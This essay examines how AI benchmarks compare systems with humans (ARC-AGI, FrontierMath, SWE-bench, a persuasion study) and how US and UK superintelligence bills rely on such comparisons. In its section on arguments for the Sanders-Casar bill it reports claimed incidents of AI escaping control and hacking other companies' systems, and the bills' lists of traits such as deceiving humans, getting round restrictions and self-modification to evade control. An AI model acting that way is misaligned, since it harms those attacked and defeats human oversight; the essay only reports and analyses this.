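Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, describe how they tried out candidate puzzles on 407 people from a wide range of occupations. They paid each person $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. For the sets that score AI systems, they kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved. That is what the foundation's human score of 100% means, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* web page explains. The same study supports several other figures:

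| Way of counting | Human score |
|---|---|
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |
| Average success rate per puzzle, final collection | 75% |
| All attempts in the study, including at discarded puzzles | 62% |
| Average test-taker, on the foundation's website | 60% |
| Outside estimate for the 120 puzzles that rank AI systems | 53% or lower |

The last figure comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. On average, nine or ten people tried each of those 120 puzzles and about 4.8 solved it, a success rate of 48% to 53%. According to the post, the 75% figure is higher because the collection includes easier training puzzles.

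The same people can score 53% on average as individuals and 100% as a group, if a puzzle counts as solved when at least two of them solve it. Suppose ten people try each puzzle and each independently has a 53% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is then 99.4%. Some very hard puzzles also pass this rule. If only one person in nine could solve a puzzle, at least two of nine testers would still solve it about 26% of the time.

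One setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which is above or below the average human score depending on whether nine or ten people tried each puzzle. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, which is above every human average in the table but below 100%. A statute that banned systems that "match human performance on ARC-AGI-2" would cover Gemini only if the court used an average, rather than 100%, as the measure of human performance.

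Participants' incentives probably lowered the human scores too. Each session lasted 90 minutes however many puzzles people solved, so those who wanted to earn more did best to skip the hard ones. Chollet and colleagues also counted anyone who looked at a puzzle for more than five seconds as having attempted it.

### ARC-AGI-3: which player is the human?

The third version, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, sets out a score that rewards learning quickly. For each level,

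score = (actions the human baseline needed / actions the AI system needed)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. The foundation caps the credit for beating the human baseline, gives later levels more weight, and averages over all the games.

The formula uses a single human baseline. The Decoder reported that at launch this was the second-best of about ten first-time players. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), the baseline changed to the median player on 14 April. If the second-best player finishes a level in 20 actions, and the median player and an AI system each take 30, the system scores 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The foundation said the change made the score less sensitive to one person's luck, and that its revisions raised scores overall by only about half a percentage point.

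The foundation calculates its "median player" only from players who finished the level, so on the hardest levels it leaves out most of the people who tried. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Across all 25, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The foundation still describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, because at least two people finished each one. Most people who came to its testing centre would have scored well below 100% on the scale it uses for AI.

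### One model, two harnesses

At launch, the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation originally planned to report official scores without any harness, the software around a model during a test. In the foundation's own experiments, Opus 4.6 had scored 0.0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with a harness that university researchers had built. On another game, it had scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

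OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official set-up understated its models' abilities. One setting kept the model's earlier reasoning between moves, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the foundation tested it both ways. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for preserving reasoning and condensing conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works before it answers:

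| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra's best score was well short of the human level. With the adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

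TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement on that harness was still large, but it was about eightfold rather than nearly thirteenfold.

The foundation now reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person playing a game remembers the previous moves without choosing which notes to keep. But the foundation also believes a true AGI should be able to cope with the Standard harness. A developer would prefer the adapter when announcing a milestone and the Standard harness when facing a ban, so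 a statute would have to specify which to use.

The law might also have to mention cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human players at most about $18 for each game they tried. If the law counted a system as matching people only when it did so at a similar price, Astra would fail, because it cost at least 19 times as much per game.

### Errors in the tests

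A benchmark score also depends on whether the answer key is correct. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human checks, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In the hardest group, it corrected or removed 19 of 50.

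If a third of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect mathematician scores about 67%. Under a law that applied to systems scoring at least 90%, no system could have crossed the threshold on the original test, however capable it was. After the key was corrected, a capable system could cross it without having changed.

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch discloses this, but a court would probably want a test in which no regulated company had a stake.

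SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to grade models' fixes for 500 real software bugs, has similar faults. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and it stopped treating the benchmark as a good measure of coding ability.

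Tests that wrongly reject correct repairs lower scores and prior exposure to the problems raises them, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out. OpenAI's audit sampled only problems that models failed, so it would tend to miss tests that wrongly accept a bad repair, because those would mostly be among the problems that models pass.

### Who should take the test

Wei, Paskov and colleagues, in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), offer a checklist for choosing and reporting a human comparison group. The items to report include how testers recruited people, what qualifications they required, how many people took part, and what instructions, time, tools and pay participants got. Wei and colleagues applied the checklist to 115 published comparisons and found frequent shortcomings. Their advice resembles Costa's, that people and machines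 should have matching tools and time.

The details matter because the groups behind a "human score" can have little in common. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about AI systems playing games, uses three benchmarks with three kinds of human reference:

- ARC-AGI-3 uses members of the public who have never seen the game, and takes the median of those who finish each level.
- AI GameStore uses 106 people from an online recruitment service and takes the median score of everyone who played.
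- Baby Vision uses 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree and takes their average accuracy.

A system could score above the human level on AI GameStore and below it on Baby Vision partly because the Baby Vision group is more educated and sets a higher standard. Even the size of a group can be uncertain. The foundation counts 458 people in its ARC-AGI-3 study, while *VISTA* gives 486.

None of these groups consists of experts, which is reasonable for puzzles that anyone should be able to solve. A legal test that refers to experts needs a much more demanding study.

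### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a study by a team from Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and two other universities. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. In the main experiments, participants rated how far they agreed with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers measured how many points further a persuader moved opinion than a non-political chat did.

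They recruited increasingly strong opponents for the AI and paid them to try hard:

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, small bonus for the best | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | £24 an hour, about 3 hours' practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
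| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | £30 an hour, about 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about 16 hours' paid preparation | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The best persuaders in all but the first group could also win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the policies they thought they could argue best, and the coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

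The AI beat every human group, so the choice of group did not change which side won here. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

The result depended much more on speed. The AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 points either way. They think the AI wins by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when they slowed it down. The accuracy of the claims made little difference.

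A court asked whether AI "exceeds expert humans" at persuasion could answer yes, because speed is part of what the AI can do, or no, because the AI has no measurable advantage at equal speed. The first answer seems better for a law, because a campaign that used AI to persuade voters would not slow it down. But that depends on which harm legislators have in mind, and an instruction to test AI and humans under "matching conditions" would lead to the second answer.

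The outcome also depends on when testers measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI still led by 1.5 points, but finding a lead of that size in a single group would take a much larger sample.

In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect.

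The study covers only text exchanges between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may do better in person or with someone who already trusts them, and that experienced politicians or salespeople might do better than the groups they recruited. They also stopped persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which kept out AI-written answers but removed a tool that real campaigners have. The study still satisfies the checklist better than almost any other comparison with experts, and it took seven months to test one skill.

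### Definitions of AGI as comparisons

AGI definitions extend this kind of comparison to nearly everything people can do. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. It warns that courts in many countries give an undefined word its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean by it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) points out that most AGI definitions don't specify which people and which tasks they mean.

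Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) defines levels of AI performance by comparison with humans. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. To count as general at a given level, a system must reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. DeepMind rated the leading language models of the time as Emerging.

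Because of the word "most", a system's rating depends on which tasks the testers choose. If a system reaches the 90th percentile on nine of 20 tasks, or 45%, it is not Expert. If the testers drop three tasks that it does badly, it reaches the 90th percentile on nine of 17, or 53%, and becomes Expert without any change in what it can do.

A 2025 proposal by 33 researchers defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a "well-educated adult". The score covers ten broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them.

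The component scores are more useful than the total. A system with perfect marks for nine abilities and no lasting memory would score 90%, but it would lack something every well-educated adult has. The memory score can also depend on the harness, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 do. If testers count notes that software stores outside the model, many current systems have some lasting memory. The 2025 proposal treats such notes as a workaround that hides a missing ability.

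A 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute used the strictest of the three definitions. To count as AGI, a system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so missing that threshold in one occupation is enough to fail.

That rule is clear, but testing it would take a great deal of work. Giving two days of work to 30 professionals in each of 200 occupations would take 12,000 working days, or more than 50 years of one person's time. The results would still be rough. The third-best score among 30 people is a natural estimate of the 90th percentile, but at 95% confidence the person who earned it could be anywhere from about the 78th percentile to the 98th.

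The verdicts on GPT-6 Astra, for example, differ widely. The assessments below combine test results with inference because fully testing Astra against skilled people would take a great deal of work.

| Test | Compared with | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Median of untrained players who finish each level | Above with one harness, below with the other |
| DeepMind, Competent | Median skilled adult, most non-physical tasks | Plausibly yes, depending on the tasks |
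| Well-educated adult | Ten abilities, including lasting memory | Probably no, unless stored notes count as memory |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional, every mainly non-physical occupation | Almost certainly no |

The last verdict has the best support. By OpenAI's estimate, its agents were still failing most of its longer internal research tasks in October, and a strong professional would presumably do much better. On the first test, ARC Prize says Astra surpassed human action efficiency but doesn't claim it is AGI. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most work.

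Aguilera Briones similarly tested the general claim that current AI counts as AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under only one of six approaches to defining AGI, the one that scores task performance. It failed or was not certified under three others. Of the remaining two, one required evidence about jobs and the other does not produce a yes-or-no answer. One person chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve less weight than the variation among them.

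Aguilera Briones also asks who has the authority to adopt, certify and revise a definition, and what they gain from the result. For several years, a commercial contract settled that question for one definition of AGI.

### The clause in the OpenAI-Microsoft contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, in return for rights to use its technology. Those rights excluded AGI, which OpenAI describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI could therefore make a declaration from which it stood to gain, based on a comparison with humans that did not specify the tasks, the group of people or the test.

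In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a different test, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits, the maximum that its earliest investors could receive. Profits are far easier to check than whether a system outperforms people, but the amount has little to do with human ability. A company with a moderately good product could reach it by having many customers, while one that gave away a brilliant product might not. The word "capable" also made the test somewhat vague again, since it allowed a claim about future profits.

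OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the claim. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI.

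The panel removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the announcement did not say who would sit on it or how they would test a system. The choice among the definitions above could have led experts to opposite verdicts on the same model, and billions of dollars in shared revenue would have depended on that choice.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their terms again. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, with a cap on the total, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs until 2032. For both the payments and the licence, the companies have replaced a test of whether AI outperforms people with fixed dates.

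## US bills that define superintelligence by comparison with humans

Legislators who want to ban superintelligence have to define it, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft could replace their AGI test with a date. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. People who break it could go to prison for up to 20 years, so a jury might have to decide whether an AI system exceeds human ability. The bill is still in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it.

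### The wordings of September 2026

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Sanders's Senate office used the looser phrase "surpass human intelligence" in a press release the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

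By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed the definition. In their announcement, which the Orlando Advocate republished, a system must exceed human performance "across most domains". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the introduced text, S. 5493, which Congress would vote on, similarly covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks.

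Suppose everyone agreed on a list of 100 domains. The two wordings would then treat these invented systems differently:

| System | Summary of 3 September | Introduced text |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to people in 60 domains, ahead in none | Covered | Not covered |
| Ahead in 35, behind in 65 | Covered if 35 is "a broad range" | Not covered |
| Ahead in 55, far behind in 45 | Covered | Covered |
| Far ahead in hacking, virology and AI research, behind in 97 | Probably not covered | Not covered |

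The last system might be the most dangerous of the four, and neither comparison with humans would reliably cover it. The sponsors rely on other parts of the bill for such cases.

The narrower wording is still much broader than what researchers usually mean by superintelligence. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which reserves the term for AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Another Senate bill, S. 2604, uses wording similar to the sponsors' to define AGI, a lower level of capability. According to BillTrack50, the bill defines AGI as systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks.

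### Disempowering humanity, and the precursors

The second part of the definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The September 3 summary gave "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as an example, and the later announcement dropped undermining. That change was sensible because a system that writes effective propaganda might be said to undermine a government.

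Nobody can test this ability directly, so prosecutors would have to rely on experts who extrapolate from smaller exercises, such as simulated break-ins. The defence would call experts who extrapolate differently. Whether a system has the ability also depends on the resources it can reach, since a model with access to thousands of computers can do more than the same model in a sealed laboratory.

A prosecutor might never need either part of the definition, because the bill also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the text defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get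 round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

These capabilities are easier to prove than superiority in most domains, but some are very broad. A successful attack on a test computer shows that a model can hack. Under a literal reading, however, a chatbot that can bluff in a card game has the capacity to deceive humans. "Uplift" raises the question of which group to compare against, as the developers' own weapons thresholds do, and "greatly accelerate" needs a number. "Possess" could also cover someone who downloads a published model and never runs it.

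### The pause, the department and the penalties

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The EU uses the same figure but does not stop work on systems that reach it. Officials could apply this part of the bill with the methods the European Commission already uses to count compute.

The end of the pause is harder to identify. Stan reports that it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Staffing depends on money from Congress, so a later Congress could prolong the pause by underfunding the department.

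Once the pause ended, companies could build or sell advanced AI only if the department had granted them a charter. They would have to show officials their plans before starting development, and obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department could order a dangerous system to be modified, disconnected from the internet or disabled, and would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

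The prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside such companies, who recklessly violate the law. A company could forfeit assets and intellectual property, and could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But a court can recognise a nuclear weapon from its materials and design, without a comparison group.

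### What a prosecutor would have to prove

In a criminal trial the government must prove each element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor relying on the comparison with humans would first have to establish which humans it refers to. The average adult cannot read a brain scan, draft a merger agreement or prove a theorem. If "human" means the average adult, a system with modest skill in these fields already exceeds human performance. If it means a working specialist, the same system may fall short in all of them, and if it means the best person alive, very few systems would qualify in any field.

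Another problem is deciding what counts as a domain. A domain could be one of the 21 cognitive abilities in the US Labor Department's occupational database, such as memorisation or deductive reasoning, or one of the more than 800 occupations into which federal statisticians sort jobs. A system could lead in most of the abilities and still do most of the jobs badly, because a job combines many abilities over weeks or months. The alternative term, "tasks", is even more flexible, since writing a letter in 50 languages could count as one task or 50.

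"Most" presumably means more than half, but measurement error makes a bare majority hard to prove. Suppose the court accepts 20 domains, so that a system must lead in at least 11, and each test detects a real lead 90% of the time. If a system leads in exactly 11, the tests will detect all 11 leads only about 31% of the time (0.9^11), assuming independent tests and no false leads elsewhere. Prosecutors would usually lose even though the system is over the threshold. If it leads in 15, the tests will find at least 11 leads about 99% of the time. The test would therefore often miss systems just past the threshold, where a cautious developer would most want an answer.

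The bill also sets no margin, so a lead of one point could count as much as a lead of 50. The earlier phrase "match or exceed" would have been harder to apply, because no experiment can show that two performances are exactly equal. Statisticians instead show that one is not worse than the other by more than a set amount, such as five percentage points, and someone would have to choose that amount.

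The result also depends on the harness, as the two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra show. The bill makes development itself an offence, so the relevant harness might be the one the company had built when training ended, or the best one anybody could have built by then.

The phrase "easily be modified" would partly settle that question by covering abilities a system does not yet show. It appears in the 3 September summary and in an earlier Senate bill, S. 2938, but not in the 23 September announcement. Fine-tuning falls between changing two settings, which is surely easy, and another full training run, which surely isn't, and how much work it takes depends on the skill of whoever does it. A rule could set a limit on modification, such as 1% of the original training compute. Without one, a company could be liable for an improvement it had not thought of.

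### GPT-6 Astra against the text

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could have quoted him under the wording published that day, because many definitions of AGI, like that wording, describe a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks. The table applies each provision to Astra and relies on inference where nobody has run a suitable test.

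| Provision | Does it cover Astra? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range (3 September) | Plausibly | Brockman's remark, and its results in hacking and games |
| Exceeds average adults in most domains | Plausibly | Most adults lack training in most professional fields |
| Exceeds skilled professionals in most domains | Unproven | OpenAI's agents still fail most of its longer research tasks |
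| Could destroy or disempower humanity | Unproven | No accepted test |
| Precursor: hacking | Almost certainly | OpenAI itself rates the model Critical for cybersecurity |
| Precursor: automates or greatly accelerates AI research | Arguable | Depends on what share of the work counts as "automate" |
| Pause at 10^25 operations | Almost certainly | Developers passed this figure in 2024 or earlier |

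The bill is named after its main definition, but that definition is the hardest to apply with certainty. Tom's Guide says the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. The bill probably would not prohibit small, older ones, but its hacking provision seems to cover at least one model already on the market.

### When a criminal law is too vague

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking away someone's liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long held that a criminal law is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it is so loose that police, prosecutors and juries can enforce it as they please.

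One of the leading cases, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), concerned an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for companies with state contracts to pay workers less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality. The Court struck the law down because employers in any area paid a range of wages and nobody could say where a locality ended. "Human cognitive performance" also covers a range, and the bill likewise does not say where a domain ends.

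In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that carried "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime, estimate how risky it was, and decide how much risk was enough. The Court objected to the combination of those uncertainties. A prosecutor who has to define a typical human and decide how many domains are enough faces a similar combination.

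A defender of the bill could reply that *Johnson* left in place the many laws that apply an imprecise standard to what a defendant actually did, and that a court applying the bill would be judging an actual AI system. The Supreme Court also upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law in *Nash v. United States* (1913), even though guilt depended on whether a restraint of trade was unreasonable. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the law often makes a person's fate depend on judging a matter of degree correctly.

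Drug law is a closer parallel because it also sets a criminal threshold by comparison, banning substances that are "substantially similar" to certain illegal drugs. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the dealer knew what he was dealing in, and reasoned that this requirement eases concerns about vagueness. But chemists can write down the structure of the listed drug, while the bill has no equivalent description of human performance.

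### How recklessness changes the objection

The bill's recklessness requirement may help it in the same way. In criminal law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors would therefore have to show that executives knew their system might well have crossed the bill's threshold and went ahead anyway. If a company had written that it "cannot rule out" having crossed it, as OpenAI did about its own Critical threshold, its executives could hardly claim they were unaware of the risk. The Supreme Court accepted in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that a mental-state requirement can reduce vagueness, especially when the complaint is that the law doesn't give fair warning.

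A recklessness requirement does less to prevent arbitrary enforcement. A person can be reckless about whether a gun is loaded because everyone agrees what "loaded" means. If jurors cannot define superintelligence, they cannot easily identify the risk an executive ignored.

Reason makes the opposite criticism, that the same requirement lets prosecutors punish people who did not intend to break the law. Requiring knowledge instead would answer that criticism and make the bill easier to defend in court, since *McFadden* concerned a law that required knowledge. However, it would reward executives, who control most of the testing, for avoiding finding out what their systems could do.

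A vagueness challenge would probably not defeat the whole bill. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it as vague when applied to others. The bill would clearly cover a system that outperformed every specialist in every field. Courts also tend to strike down only the defective part of a statute, so the pause at 10^25 operations could survive even if the human comparison did not.

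### Arguments for and against the bill

The sponsors' main argument is that the danger is severe. Their press release describes incidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked other companies' systems. It also lists those companies' past promises to stop or pause if their technology became unsafe, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep them. Casar calls the technology "less regulated than the average food truck". On this view, legislators should accept an imprecise threshold, because one that is too broad delays some products, while one that is too narrow could allow irreversible harm.

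The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report, quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer, Swante Scholz, thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Reason's main objection is that the bill punishes people for what systems could do, before anyone has been harmed. It points out that the sponsors' announcement describes today's models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, both of which are on the bill's list of banned traits. This is a strong argument against presenting the bill as a ban on a future technology. But the sponsors may not regard covering today's models as a mistake. Casar said in September that the bill would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, including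 AI that develops new AI in place of humans.

Others agree that superintelligence is dangerous but object to the proposed remedy. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Roll Call also reports that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory US pause without an international agreement because China could keep developing AI. Sanders responds by citing Reagan's nuclear treaty with Gorbachev, and the bill would direct the government to seek such agreements.

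Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. That bill would not need to compare AI with humans across most domains. But Reason notes that S. 5493 uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the new bill would need a definition. A test based on the pace of progress would run into the same problem METR had at Anthropic, where its estimate was too imprecise to show whether progress had doubled.

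Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed his own legislation to slow AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think his proposal would still allow dangerous progress, and that Casar and Sanders are pressing for their ban instead.

### Letting the department write the test

Supporters can answer most of the measurement problems by pointing to the new department, whose regulators could publish a list of domains, a reference group, a test harness and a margin, then revise them as tests improve. Congress rarely writes technical limits itself, and it has already delegated similar decisions about drugs. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug, which made producing it a crime, because Congress had set conditions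 for using the power.

The statute would have to clearly give the department the power to define superintelligence. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law, but Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term. If the ban took effect before the department had written its rule, prosecutors would have only the statute's wording to rely on. Supporters may not think there is time to wait for the rule, since Meta's AI chief wrote in November that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

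A regulation would make findings about whether a system is superintelligent repeatable, but not necessarily correct. Companies could prepare for a published test, and a department under political pressure could change the threshold, as officials did when they set the 2026 chip limits just above products they wanted to allow. Testing against skilled professionals in every field would also remain very expensive.

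The bill's approval system offers a better route. If a company must get permission for any system trained with 10^25 operations or more, a prosecutor needs to prove only the compute total, the lack of permission and the required mental state. The department could consider the comparison with people when deciding whether to approve a system, and the company could challenge a refusal in civil court. Experts would still disagree about whether a system was superintelligent, but a criminal conviction would not depend on which expert's list of domains the jury preferred. Smaller systems would still fall under the precursor ban, and disputes about its wording would continue.

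### Evaluation under S. 2938

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which has been in committee since September 2025, defines superintelligence partly by comparison with humans. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises the definition in three parts, under which a system operates autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and could modify itself to get around human control. The bill text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) requires a system to show "all of the characteristics", or to be easily modifiable to show them.

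The comparison in S. 2938 is slightly looser than the one in S. 5493, because a system only has to match people. The bill's other two conditions make its definition narrower overall. A system that beat people in most domains but needed instructions every few minutes would fall under S. 5493 and not S. 2938.

The definition's wording matters much less in S. 2938, because a developer's duties depend on how much computation it uses in training. Anyone who trains a system with more than 10^26 operations would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers who refused, or who released a system without complying, would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials would use the definition of superintelligence only to decide what to look for, so an unclear definition would waste some of their time but would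 not lead to anyone being convicted.

The compute threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 is ten times the one in S. 5493, the Sanders-Casar pause. A training run of 4 × 10^25 operations would have to stop under S. 5493 but would not need testing under S. 2938. S. 2938 would also let officials consider drastic remedies, including nationalisation in extreme cases. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a permanent plan with test results and recommendations on standards or licensing, so legislators would have some measurements before they chose a threshold.

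## The UK superintelligence bill and draft treaty limits

The US bills depend on comparing AI with people. A British bill instead bans any AI system that could overpower the state, regardless of how it compares with people. Researchers have also drafted a treaty that avoids the comparison by capping the computation in a training run.

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, drafted the British bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November.

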